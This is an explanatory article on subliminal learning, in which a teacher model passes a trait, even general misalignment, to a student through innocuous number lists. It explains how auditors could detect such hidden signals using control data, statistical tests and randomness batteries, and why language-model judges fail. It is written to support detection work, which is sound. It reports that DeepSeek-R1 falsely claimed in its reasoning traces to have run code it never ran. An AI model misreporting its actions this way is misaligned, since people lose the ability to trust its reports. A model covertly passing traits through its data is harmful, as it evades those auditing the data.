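# Detecting hidden statistical structure in numbers written by language models

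## How a list of numbers can carry a trait, and what a test must find

Language models often learn from text that other language models wrote, and they can pick up dispositions that the text never mentions. Lists of numbers are the best-studied case. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, print one that came from Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, after they had told it that it loved owls and asked it to continue a short series:

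817, 53, 29, 751, 372, 43, 19, 582, 291, 857

The first five numbers repeat the series in the request, and the model added the other five. Nothing in the list refers to owls. But when Hadley and Gultepe trained fresh copies of the model on 30,000 such lists per animal, the copies became more likely to name that animal as their favourite. With a larger model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the rate of naming that animal rose to almost 100%.

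Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect, which they named subliminal learning, in a 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in 2026. The teacher is the model that writes the data, the student is the model that then trains on it, and the trait is the disposition that passes from the teacher to the student, here a liking for one animal. This trait is easy to test because anyone can ask a model for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also transmitted misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, which is why the effect worries people who train models on machine-written data.

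Someone auditing a file of such lists for a trait can use statistical tests to check whether the numbers are random or whether two datasets come from the same source. How much these tests help depends on how a trait gets into the numbers.

### The standard experiment

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the original experiment with the original code, and their description gives the details. They start from an ordinary chat model, the reference model, and turn it into a teacher with a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before every request. The instruction tells the model that it loves owls, thinks about them all the time and should let this love into its answers. Other studies install the trait by fine-tuning, which means further training, or with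 a steering vector, a fixed set of values that they add to the model's internal activations while it writes.

The teacher then receives requests that have nothing to do with animals. Each request gives a few starting numbers and asks for up to ten more, of at most three digits each, without commentary. Both the starting numbers and the wording vary. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of possible requests at about 640,000. The teacher writes 30,000 answers. A filter discards every answer that is not purely a list in the right format, so that no words about owls get through. The experimenters then cut the remainder to 10,000 to give every student the same amount of data.

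The student is a fresh copy of the reference model, without the owl instruction. It trains for three passes over the 10,000 requests and answers, then answers 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each. A control student trains the same way on control data, which are lists that the reference model, with no trait, wrote in answer to the same kind of request.

The relevant comparison is between these two students, because training on thousands of number lists changes a model whatever the lists contain. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, saw this in small models. Long training on numbers damaged both groups' general command of language about equally, but the control students did not acquire the preference.

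### How much transfers

The reproduction confirmed the original result for animals in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and also tested other traits and models. The effects were largest for politicians. Donald Trump's name appeared in about 0.06% of a Qwen control student's answers, and in about 78% of the answers from a student trained on lists from a Trump-loving teacher. But students trained on lists from teachers who loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Google's Gemma 3 4B showed a smaller effect than Qwen, and Ministral 8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost none for any trait.

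van der Weijden and colleagues also expected that shorter numbers would leave less room for a hidden signal. The opposite happened. Transfer in Qwen grew stronger as they went from three digits to two and then to one, for every animal except the panda. They suggest that fewer possible numbers concentrate the signal.

Some of this unevenness comes from the student's training rather than the lists. Most of these experiments use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size the experimenter sets by choosing its rank. Nief and colleagues found that a liking for eagles transferred weakly at rank 8, the setting of the original study, and strongly at rank 64. The system prompt also mattered. One of their students named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when given the same system prompt as in training, and in 12.9% when given none. They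 saw no transfer in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe got close to 100% in the same model with three times the data and different training settings.

An auditor therefore can't rule out a trait in a dataset just because one student trained on it was unaffected. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the teacher's trait from lists that had produced no transfer in a student, so the numbers can carry a signal that the usual training fails to pick up.

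### Why the numbers have to differ

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or, here, a number or a digit. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampler draws one. At temperature 1, the usual setting in these experiments, the sampler uses these probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens.

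Suppose that after a run of numbers the reference model gives 43 a probability of 1.0%, and the owl instruction raises this to 1.2%. No single list could show the change, but over 10,000 such occasions 43 would appear about 120 times instead of 100, and training would push a student slightly but consistently towards writing it more often.

Hu and colleagues give the formal version. Training lowers the student's loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the student assigned to what the teacher actually wrote. This average splits into two parts:

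loss = *H*(teacher) + *D*(teacher ‖ student)

*H* is the entropy of the teacher's answers, the unpredictability that no student can reduce. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*<sub>teacher</sub> / *p*<sub>student</sub>) over the teacher's answers. It is zero only if the two models agree on every probability. If the owl instruction left all the teacher's probabilities unchanged, the untrained student would already match the teacher, *D* would be zero, and the student could learn only sampling noise from the lists. So if a student reliably acquires the trait, the instruction must have shifted the teacher's probabilities.

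Hu and colleagues used Qwen to score number lists from four Qwen teachers, each instructed to love an animal. The average loss was 0.410 when Qwen was given the teacher's actual instruction and 0.516 when it was given its default system prompt. The gap of 0.106 estimates *D*, apart from any effect of the format filter, but does not show how the lists differ. Some numbers might occur more often overall, their order might change, or the teacher might respond differently to particular starting numbers without changing how often each number occurs overall.

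Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains why a student that learns to imitate a teacher's numbers also changes its favourite animal. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarise it in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, a single, sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. The same weights produce both the numbers and the answers about animals, so training on the numbers can also transfer the preference. The theorem assumes that both models start from the same weights, and transfer between different models is more erratic.

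However, a teacher that gets its trait from a system prompt has exactly the same weights as the student, so here the theorem is at best an analogy. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more direct account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the system prompt pushes the model's internal activations in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the numbers creates a similar push in the student. Hadley and Gultepe looked for such a constant push in students of prompted teachers and did not find it. The mechanism therefore remains in dispute, but the probabilities shift whether or not this account is correct.

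### What a statistical test reports

Someone suspects that a coin is biased, tosses it 100 times and gets 60 heads. The null hypothesis is the assumption under test, in this case that the coin is fair. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the null hypothesis is true. Here it is about 5.7%, the probability that a fair coin gives 60 or more heads, or 40 or fewer.

Before tossing the coin, the tester chooses a threshold and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value falls below it. NIST's *Level of Significance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 as typical choices. At 0.05, the tester would reject at 61 heads but not at 60. A fair coin will still sometimes produce 61 heads, and the tester will then raise a false alarm, which in randomness testing means concluding that a random sequence is non-random.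 The threshold limits how often this happens.

Power is the probability that a test detects a real bias. With 100 tosses and a threshold of 0.05, the test detects a coin that lands heads 60% of the time in about 46% of attempts. It detects a 51% coin in about 4% of attempts, barely more often than it wrongly flags a fair coin. With 10,000 tosses, it detects the 51% coin about half the time. A negative result therefore means little unless we know how small a bias the test could have detected. A low p-value is not the probability that the coin is fair, and it does not show what caused the bias.

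### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A test of number lists can address any of three questions, each with its own null hypothesis.

| Question | Null hypothesis | What the auditor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Are the numbers random? | Every number is equally likely and independent of the others | The lists with ideal random numbers |
| Do they differ from a control? | Both sets of lists come from the same distribution | The lists with control data |
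| Does the difference belong to a trait? | Models without the trait differ from each other just as much and in the same way | The difference with those among several trait-free models |

Any language model is likely to fail a test of randomness. van der Weijden and colleagues plotted the numbers in 30,000 lists from a panda-loving Qwen teacher and found peaks, mostly at numbers with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. The control data had the same peaks. With enough data, a randomness test would reject both files, but it would not show which teacher loved pandas. In another of Hadley and Gultepe's owl lists, the teacher was given 988, 86, 218, 192 and 483 and answered with the same five numbers, each twice, in a jumbled order. That list is far from random, but it has no visible connection with owls.

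Passing the test would not show that the file is free of hidden structure either. A teacher could always open its answer with the first starting number plus seven, going back to zero after 999. If the starting numbers are random, the opening numbers are random too, and a test run only on the answers will not detect the rule. NIST gives a similar warning about its own randomness tests, which people use to check the generators behind cryptographic keys. It says no set of statistical tests can "absolutely certify a generator" as fit for a particular use.

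Control data remove the habits that all lists from a model share, but a trait is not the only possible cause of a difference from the control. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, compared models by looking for characters that one of them wrote more often at a given position, such as an 8 as the second digit. They counted a difference only if it appeared in both halves of the data, with 12,288 answers per model in each half. Answers written under two neutral system prompts, neither of which mentioned a trait, differed in 8 to 40 such features. A two-sample test, which checks whether two datasets come from the same distribution, would correctly flag these replicated differences, but an auditor would be wrong to infer a trait from them. The noise floor is the size of difference that already appears between trait-free models, and a difference has to exceed it before a trait becomes a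 plausible explanation.

Finding no difference is also weak evidence. In the reproduction, a simple classifier could barely tell the panda lists from the control lists, yet students trained on the panda lists still came to prefer pandas.

Even when a difference clears the noise floor and the trait caused it, its effect on a student may point to the wrong trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) tested teachers with 30 different traits in each of 30 experimental conditions. They trained students on the teachers' data and measured how much the log-probability of each candidate answer rose. In 678 of the 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own trait. For example, lists from a teacher that liked emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". An auditor who trains a student on suspect lists and sees it shift towards green has therefore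 learned something about the teacher but cannot tell exactly what its instruction was.

### Why language-model judges are not enough

A quicker way to audit the lists would be to show them to a capable language model and ask what is odd about them. According to Hadley and Gultepe, Cloud and colleagues used outside models as judges and also tried in-context learning, in which a model reads the examples in its prompt instead of training on them. Neither method identified the trait, even with hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt.

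Later judges have had easier tasks and mixed success. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) showed judges two candidate system prompts, asked which had produced a given list, and added up the scores over 30 lists. Amram measured performance by AUC, the probability that a set of owl lists gets a higher owl score than a set from the other source; guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. On owls against trains, the model that had written the lists reached 0.61 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 0.68. Both reached about 0.77 on owls against eagles.

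The odd result came from comparing numbers written under the owl prompt with numbers written under no trait prompt, where the two judges scored 0.02 and 0.21. Guessing would have scored close to 0.5, so the judges were reacting to a real difference between the two sets but consistently attributing it to the wrong source. An auditor without labelled examples could not have known that the verdicts needed reversing.

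Hu and colleagues set a harder task, with no candidates to choose from. They asked GPT-5.4-mini to propose system prompts that might have produced the lists. Over many rounds, they showed it examples from the data and the scores of its earlier proposals. The model did not name the animal in any of 20 runs. One of its proposals described a strict solver of number puzzles, which fits the task but omits the teacher's love of cats.

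Such lists give a judge that looks for meaning little evidence. But a test that counts across 10,000 lists, with up to 100,000 numbers in total, can detect shifts far too small to notice in any one list.

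## How numbers written by language models differ from random ones

Counting across 10,000 lists will reveal structure in any language model's numbers, whether or not the model has a trait. Models write some numbers more often than others, avoid round ones and rarely write the same digit twice in a row. These patterns can look like a hidden signal to anyone who expects random numbers.

### Favourite numbers

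The simplest check is to ask a model for one random number many times. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, did this with six models, including Google's Gemini 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was tested on three ranges, in seven languages and at six temperatures, with 100 separate calls per combination, for a total of 75,600 calls across the six models. The most common answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100. For 1 to 10, Gemini 2.0, GPT-4o-mini and Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 7 about 80% of the time. For 1 to 100, four of the six models never gave a number below 20 or above 90.

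At a temperature of 0.8, GPT-4o-mini gave 8 different numbers between 1 and 100 in a run of 100 calls, and a run of 1,000 calls added only two more.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found even stronger favourites in GPT-4o. They made 200 calls for each range. Asked for a number between 1 and 100, it picked 42 in 78% of calls, and asked for one between 1 and 10, it picked 7 in 97%. When they told it not to pick 42, it picked 37 in 52% of calls. Models from five other families concentrated on 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

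Counting answers gives only an estimate of the model's probabilities. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, computed them directly for 18 families of open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probability of a number *n* is

*P*(*n*) = sum over spellings of [*p*(tokens of the spelling) × *p*(stop)]

The spellings are the number with and without a leading space, which many models store as different tokens. The last factor is the probability that the model stops after the number. Without it, the probability of "1" would also include the probability of every other answer that begins with 1, such as 17.

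Ansari then used total variation distance to measure how far each model was from an even distribution. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical sets to 1 for sets with no overlap. The table compares base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned models, which have had further training in answering requests. It counts most tuned models twice, once under each of two prompt formats.

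| Range | Most common favourite, tuned | Median distance from even, tuned | Most common favourite, base | Median distance from even, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 (30 of 33) | 0.68 | 3 (13 of 16) | 0.18 |
| 1 to 10 | 7 (28 of 33) | 0.74 | 7 (11 of 16) | 0.19 |
| 1 to 20 | 14 (12 of 33) | 0.70 | 15 (5 of 16) | 0.20 |
| 1 to 30 | 17 (14 of 33) | 0.74 | 17 (6 of 16) | 0.20 |
| 1 to 100 | 42 (13 of 33) | 0.84 | 50 (4 of 16) | 0.24 |

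Models agree less on a favourite number as the range grows. For numbers between 1 and 30, the tuned Gemma 3 4B put practically all its probability on 17, while the tuned Qwen3-1.7B put 99% on 15 and 0.04% on 17. An auditor therefore can't use one list of "normal" favourites for all models.

Tuned models are more alike in the numbers they avoid than in the ones they favour. They almost never returned the first or last number of a range. Between 1 and 100, multiples of 10 received almost none of the probability that an even spread would give them. Ansari also excluded the ends of that range, the multiples of 5 and each model's favourite, and found that the remaining odd numbers received about twice as much probability as the even ones.

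Newer models also choose unevenly between equivalent options. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 written choices between such options, including dice rolls, directions and brands, and repeated each choice 50 times. A model scores 1 if it spreads its answers evenly and 0 if it always gives the same one. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT 5.1 scored 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Gemini 3.5 Flash to inspect each of four servers with equal probability. It picked one particular server in only about 0.1% of 1,024 calls. Both studies predate the strongest models of late 2026.

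### Coin tosses and repeats

Many models nearly always answer heads when asked for a single coin toss. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024) got heads from Llama 3 in all 660 tosses at temperatures up to 1.0, and only a few tails at 1.5. People also favor heads, but less strongly. Over 80% of the coin sequences they make up begin with heads.

Longer sequences tend to be too even. In 20 tosses of a fair coin, a run of at least four identical results turns up 77% of the time, but people asked to invent a random sequence tend to avoid repeats. Tuned models can avoid them even more. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), their most common random sequence contains no repeats.

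Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, measured how often a digit matched the one before it in 10,000 sequences of digits from GPT-3.5. Random digits repeat the previous digit 10% of the time. People in an earlier study did so 7.6% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 0.1% of the time. A random sequence of typical length, about 308 digits, would contain about 31 repeats, while GPT-3.5 produced roughly one repeat in every three sequences.

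Yet the digit counts in the same data were almost even. The most frequent digit, 2, made up 10.3% of the total and the least frequent, 9, made up 9.9%. Counting digits would therefore show only a very small bias, even though comparing neighbouring digits would show a very large one.

Gu and colleagues saw the same split in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they showed it all its previous answers before each new digit, it used the digits fairly evenly but tended to jump away from recent values. When they asked for 1,024 digits in a single answer, it sometimes fell into a pattern that repeated every ten digits.

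The task can also reverse the habit. One of the owl lists from Gemma 2B, described earlier, consisted entirely of the five starting numbers, each written twice.

### One long answer or a thousand short ones

Hopkins, Renda and Carbin reported in 2023 that language models favour certain numbers. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) wanted to test larger samples and more kinds of randomness. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, they tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, on 15 probability distributions. Three were simple: numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bell curve, and a weighted coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7. The other 12 were harder, in some cases because they included rare but very large values.

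They asked for the numbers in two ways. In batch generation, they asked the model for 1,000 numbers in a single answer. With independent requests, they made 1,000 separate calls, each for one number, without including the model's earlier answers. The temperature was 1.0 throughout.

For distributions with separate outcomes, such as the coin, they used the chi-square test. It compares how often each outcome occurred with how often it should occur:

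χ² = sum of (observed − expected)² / expected

For continuous distributions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compared the model's numbers with 1,000 numbers from standard software. For every value *x*, this test finds the share of each set at or below *x*, and its result is the largest gap between the two shares. A model passed if the p-value was above 0.01, so a perfect sampler would pass about 99% of the time.

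With batch generation, the median model passed one distribution out of 15. GPT-4o did best with six, and three models passed none. With independent requests, Llama 4 Scout passed one distribution, the weighted coin, and the other ten models passed none. Five of those ten missed the coin's target share by 0.32, about the error a model would make by answering 1 every time.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models do steadily worse as distributions become more complex. Most of the models fit this pattern, but GPT-4o passed all three simple distributions, none of the four in the middle group and three of the eight hardest.

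The two methods give such different results because of what the model can see. Every independent request presents the same prompt, so every answer comes from the same set of probabilities. If those probabilities favour 7, they favour it in all 1,000 calls. Zhao and colleagues write the expected error after *N* calls as

error(*N*) = Δ + noise

As the number of calls *N* grows, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, but Δ, the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, stays the same. More calls therefore make the gap easier to detect.

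In a batch, each number depends on the numbers already written. A model that has just written several high values can move to low ones, which evens out the totals. But when Zhao and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2 for longer batches, the numbers drifted away from the target beyond about 1,000. They also saw error rise gradually with independent requests, which their formula does not predict.

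A pass in batch mode is weaker evidence of randomness than it seems. Both tests ignore the order of the numbers and assume each is independent of the rest. A batch that repeated the digits 0 to 9 in order a hundred times would get a perfect chi-square score.

The lists in subliminal-learning experiments fall between these two methods. Each list has up to ten new numbers, so the later ones depend on the earlier ones, and each request gives different starting numbers. Varying the starting numbers probably spreads the answers out far more than repeating one fixed prompt would. Gu and colleagues found that models that sample badly on their own can use randomness from the prompt. When given a random number between 0 and 1, Qwen3-8B converted it into a digit or a value from a bell curve well enough to pass the corresponding tests.

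### Language, temperature and range

The language of the prompt can greatly change the numbers. Coronado-Blázquez found that Gemini 2.0, asked for a number between 1 and 10 at a temperature of 2.0, chose 7 in every English call, but in 80% of Russian calls, 54% of Spanish calls and 34% of Japanese calls. When the range was 1 to 5, the same model preferred 1 in Japanese, although models otherwise almost never chose it. Zheng and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 scored 0.78 in English and 0.18 in Chinese, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored close to 0.1 in both.

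Even the order of the options affects a model's choice. Gu and colleagues asked a model to choose randomly from "left, right, up, down, fire" and mostly got "up". When they moved "up" and "down" to the front of the list, the model tended to choose "left" and "right".

Raising the temperature flattens the probabilities, but often far too little. If the logarithms of two answers' probabilities differ by *g*, the ratio of the probabilities at temperature *T* is e<sup>*g*/*T*</sup>. Jang and colleagues measured gaps of about 14 in GPT-4o. For a 70/30 split, e<sup>14/*T*</sup> would have to equal 7/3, which requires a temperature of about 17, but OpenAI's interface allows at most 2. Gu and colleagues raised the temperature of open models as high as 10, and the samples still failed the tests, and more and more answers broke the required format.

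Some samplers also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Ansari checked a common setting that keeps only the most likely tokens, up to 95% of the total probability. At a temperature of 1.0, this setting added a median of only 0.035 to the distance from an even distribution, so most of the bias was in the model's own probabilities.

Favourites do not scale in proportion to the range. The most common favourite of tuned models was 70% of the way up the range from 1 to 10, but only 42% of the way up from 1 to 100. None of these studies of single numbers goes beyond 100, whereas the standard subliminal-learning lists use numbers up to 999. The studies therefore show what kinds of bias to expect in those lists, but not how large each bias will be.

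### Where the biases come from

A language model learns its next-token probabilities by training to predict text, and nothing in that training requires it to make all numbers equally likely when someone asks for a random one.

Human habits are one likely source of the unevenness. Ansari cites the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka, who asked passers-by for the first number between 0 and 9 that came to mind. In their results pooled with those of three earlier studies, 28.4% of 1,770 people said 7. Kubovy and Psotka suggested that 7 seems spontaneous because it is odd, is not a multiple of 3, and is not at either end or in the middle of the range.

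Coronado-Blázquez argues that models have learned how people behave when they try to be random, rather than how often numbers occur in text. The number 1 is very common in text, so a model that copied overall frequencies would choose it often, but the models almost never did. The argument is plausible but indirect, because the models' developers do not publish the training data.

Round numbers complicate this account. Coronado-Blázquez mentions an informal survey of 200,000 people by the YouTube channel Veritasium, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices between 1 and 100. Yet Ansari's base models, which had learned from human text, chose multiples of 10 about as often as a uniform random choice would. The tuned models avoided them, so if this is a human habit, it appeared in the models' answers only after the later training.

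Models also do not always show the same patterns as people. In Harrison's data, people stepped up or down by one (as in 4, 5 or 8, 7) more often than chance would predict, while GPT-3.5 did so less often than chance.

The evidence for post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, is stronger. All 15 pairs of base and tuned models that Ansari could compare became less even after tuning. Jang and colleagues followed one model, OLMo-2, through its published training stages. They measured its average distance from the requested probabilities on five small sampling tasks:

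| Stage of OLMo-2 | Average distance from target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After training on example answers | 0.321 |
| After training on preferences between answers | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.442 |

More training alone does not explain the rise. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on trillions of additional tokens without this focus on instructions, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base model's 0.203. The instruction-tuned version scored 0.540.

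Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of the tuning. They took the difference between the weights of the base and tuned Qwen2.5 models and added different amounts of it to the base model. The distance from the target was 0.198 for the base model, 0.459 with the full difference added, and 0.519 with 125% of it. This is good evidence that the change in weights causes the narrowing, although it does not show which training examples are responsible.

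The form of the bias depends on the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. Qwen models write numbers one digit at a time, so the probability of 17 is the probability of 1, times the probability of 7 after 1, times the probability of stopping. A preference for 1 as the first digit therefore raises the probability of every number that begins with 1. Llama 3.1 has a single token for each number of up to three digits, so it can favour 743 without favouring nearby numbers.

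Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, studied Qwen3-4B, which strongly prefers 17 when asked for a number between 1 and 30. They increased the activation of one internal unit just before the model began its answer, then stopped intervening. The model still wrote 1 first, but followed it with 5 instead of 7. Some of the preference for the second digit was therefore present before the model wrote the first. Huang and Liu say it is still an open question how such preferences arise in training.

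### Numbers from code

These biases appear in numbers that the model writes itself, token by token. Many current models can also write a short program, run it and report the result. The numbers then come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value (the seed) into a long sequence that looks random.

Generating random numbers by having a model run code works only if the seed changes between calls. Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, and the models reliably called a standard random-number function. But the models did not set a seed, and repeated calls returned the same results, probably because the software environment reset the seed each time. The researchers then told the models to use the current time as the seed. Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and sampled correctly, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line of code. Calls made at almost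 the same moment could still produce biased results.

An auditor should not rely on a model's account of where its numbers came from. Coronado-Blázquez ran DeepSeek-R1 locally, without any way for it to execute code. More than 60% of its reasoning traces contained a proposed Python function for drawing the number, and many of these also contained a false claim that the function had been run.

If a model runs code that uses a properly seeded random number generator, a hidden trait that changes the model's next-token probabilities should not change the generator's output, because the generator does not use those probabilities. The trait could still affect the model's other choices, such as which range it sets or which results it keeps. In the standard subliminal-learning experiment, the teacher writes its numbers directly.

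### The same peaks with and without a trait

van der Weijden and colleagues had expected an almost even spread of numbers from their Qwen teachers, not the peaks at 123, 678 and similar numbers that the panda lists share with the control lists. Qwen's habit of writing one digit at a time may contribute, since 3 is an obvious digit to write after 1 and 2, but they did not test this.

The number 123 would have been just as common if pandas had not been involved, though someone who saw only the panda file might mistake these peaks for a code.

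The classifier could barely tell the two sets of lists apart, with an AUC of 0.53. Van der Weijden and colleagues conclude that the unevenness comes from the task, and that no specific number creates the preference for pandas. The shared peaks support the first conclusion, but other models write different numbers most often, which suggests that the choice of model matters as much as the task.

A histogram isn't enough to support the second conclusion. The 30,000 lists contain at most 300,000 new numbers, or about 300 for each possible value. Chance alone typically moves a count of 300 up or down by about 17, or 6%. A histogram would therefore not reveal a trait that shifted the counts of many numbers by 2% or 3% each. It would also miss a trait that changed only the order of the numbers, or how the teacher responded to particular starting numbers.

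## Running a randomness test battery on model-written numbers

A histogram ignores order, so people who check random number generators run a randomness test battery, a fixed set of tests for different departures from ideal randomness. An auditor can run the same software on model-written lists to check whether the numbers are random. But the software requires a long stream of bits, and converting the lists into one can cause test failures unrelated to the model.

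### The batteries and the data they need

The best-known battery is NIST's Special Publication 800-22, whose current version (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010) was written for cryptographic generators. The battery's 15 tests compare a sequence of bits with independent tosses of a fair coin. The table's descriptions follow NIST's *Guide to the Statistical Tests*, and its lengths are the minimums recommended in the full document.

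| Test | What it measures | Shortest sequence, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency (monobit) | Share of ones in the whole sequence | 100 |
| Frequency within a block | Share of ones in each block | 100 |
| Runs | Number of unbroken stretches of equal bits | 100 |
| Longest run of ones | Longest stretch of ones in each block | 128 |
| Binary matrix rank | Linear dependence between 32-bit pieces | 38,912 |
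| Discrete Fourier transform | Periodic patterns | 1,000 |
| Non-overlapping template matching | How often set patterns occur, such as 000000001 | No fixed minimum; NIST's example has about 1,000,000 |
| Overlapping template matching | How often a set run of ones occurs | 1,000,000 |
| Maurer's universal | Distance between repeats of a pattern, a sign of compressibility | 387,840 |
| Linear complexity | Length of the shortest feedback register, a simple circuit, that reproduces a block | 1,000,000 |
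| Serial | Frequency of every pattern of *m* bits | Depends on *m* |
| Approximate entropy | Frequencies of patterns of *m* and *m* + 1 bits | Depends on *m* |
| Cumulative sums | Furthest drift of a running total that adds 1 for a one and subtracts 1 for a zero | 100 |
| Random excursions | Visits of that total to set values between returns to zero | 1,000,000 |
| Random excursions variant | All visits of that total to set values | 1,000,000 |

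At ten bits per number, the standard subliminal-learning dataset contains at most 1,000,000 bits, just enough for one sequence in the most demanding tests. NIST intends testers to run each test on many sequences, and asks for at least 55 to check how the p-values are distributed.

The other common batteries need far more data. Robert Brown's Dieharder extends George Marsaglia's older Diehard tests. For Fourmilab's *HotBits Pseudorandom Generator*, a web source of random numbers, the Diehard run used a file of 11,468,800 bytes, about 92 times the size of the standard dataset. Dieharder reads even more, and when a file runs out it starts again from the beginning, which can cause failures. Cryptech's *RandomnessTesting*, a set of notes from an open-source hardware security project, warns that a full Dieharder run includes tests that the software's own list marks as "suspect" or "do not use",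 and that it typically gives about one "weak" result that the tester has to resolve with more data.

TestU01, by Pierre L'Ecuyer and Richard Simard, has three general test batteries, each stricter than the last. The least strict, SmallCrush, uses about 51 million numbers, and the strictest, BigCrush, uses about 2<sup>38</sup>, or 275 billion. PractRand, by Chris Doty-Humphrey, tests a continuous stream and reports results each time the amount of data tested doubles, by default up to 32 terabytes.

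The larger randomness test batteries suit generators that can produce numbers for hours. For a file of 100,000 numbers, the practical choices are NIST's suite and a few smaller batteries in TestU01, such as Rabbit, which adjust their tests to the length of the file.

### Three tests worked through

NIST recommends starting with the monobit test, because a sequence that fails it will probably fail others too. For *n* bits, the calculation is

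*s* = |ones − zeros| / √*n*

*p* = erfc(*s* / √2)

The complementary error function, erfc, turns *s* into the probability that a fair coin would give an imbalance at least this large. Suppose 10,000 bits contain 5,150 ones and 4,850 zeros. The difference is 300 and √10,000 is 100, so *s* is 3 and *p* is 0.0027. The sequence fails at NIST's usual threshold of 0.01.

One of NIST's examples uses the first 100 binary digits of π, which contain only 42 ones. That gives an *s* of 1.6 and a *p* of 0.11, so the sequence passes. In 10,000 bits, the same share of ones would give an *s* of 16, and a fair coin has almost no chance of producing a value that large.

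The monobit test ignores order, so the sequence 010101… gets a perfect result. The runs test catches it. A run is an unbroken stretch of equal bits, and 0110001 has four of them: 0, 11, 000 and 1. If *q* is the share of ones, a random sequence has about 2*nq*(1 − *q*) runs, and the p-value is

*p* = erfc( |runs − 2*nq*(1 − *q*)| / (2√(2*n*) *q*(1 − *q*)) )

A balanced sequence of 10,000 bits should have about 5,000 runs. If it has 5,200, *p* is 0.00006. A model that avoids repeating itself can be expected to fail this way, since it switches between 0 and 1 too often.

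NIST's software skips the runs test and reports a p-value of zero if the share of ones is at least 2/√*n* away from one half, which is the same as an *s* of 4 or more. The auditor then sees two failures, but the runs test failure contains no information about order.

The serial test extends the idea to longer patterns. It counts every pattern of *m* bits, including overlapping ones, and computes

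ψ²<sub>*m*</sub> = (2<sup>*m*</sup> / *n*) × (sum of the squared counts) − *n*

ψ²<sub>*m*</sub> is zero if all patterns are equally common, and it grows as the counts become more uneven. The patterns overlap, so their counts are not independent, and NIST warns that looking up ψ²<sub>*m*</sub> itself in a chi-square table is a common mistake. The test instead computes one p-value from the increase from ψ²<sub>*m*−1</sub> to ψ²<sub>*m*</sub> and another from the change in that increase.

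The sequence 00110011… shows why the tests need to cover longer patterns. Half its bits are ones and it has the expected number of runs, so it passes the frequency and runs tests. All four two-bit patterns are also equally common. But four of the eight three-bit patterns (000, 010, 101 and 111) never occur, so the serial test with *m* = 3 decisively rejects the sequence.

NIST's suite has 15 tests, but a full run usually gives 188 p-values. With nine-bit patterns, the non-overlapping template test alone gives 148, and the two excursion tests add 26. At a threshold of 0.01, even a perfect generator will produce about two false alarms per sequence on average. NIST's own example of the random excursions test uses the first million binary digits of the constant *e*, and one of its eight p-values is 0.0078, which counts as non-random. NIST advises testers to examine more sequences when this happens.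 An auditor with a single file can't do that, and should instead lower the threshold to about 0.00005, which is 0.01 divided by 188.

### Faults in NIST's suite and the planned revision

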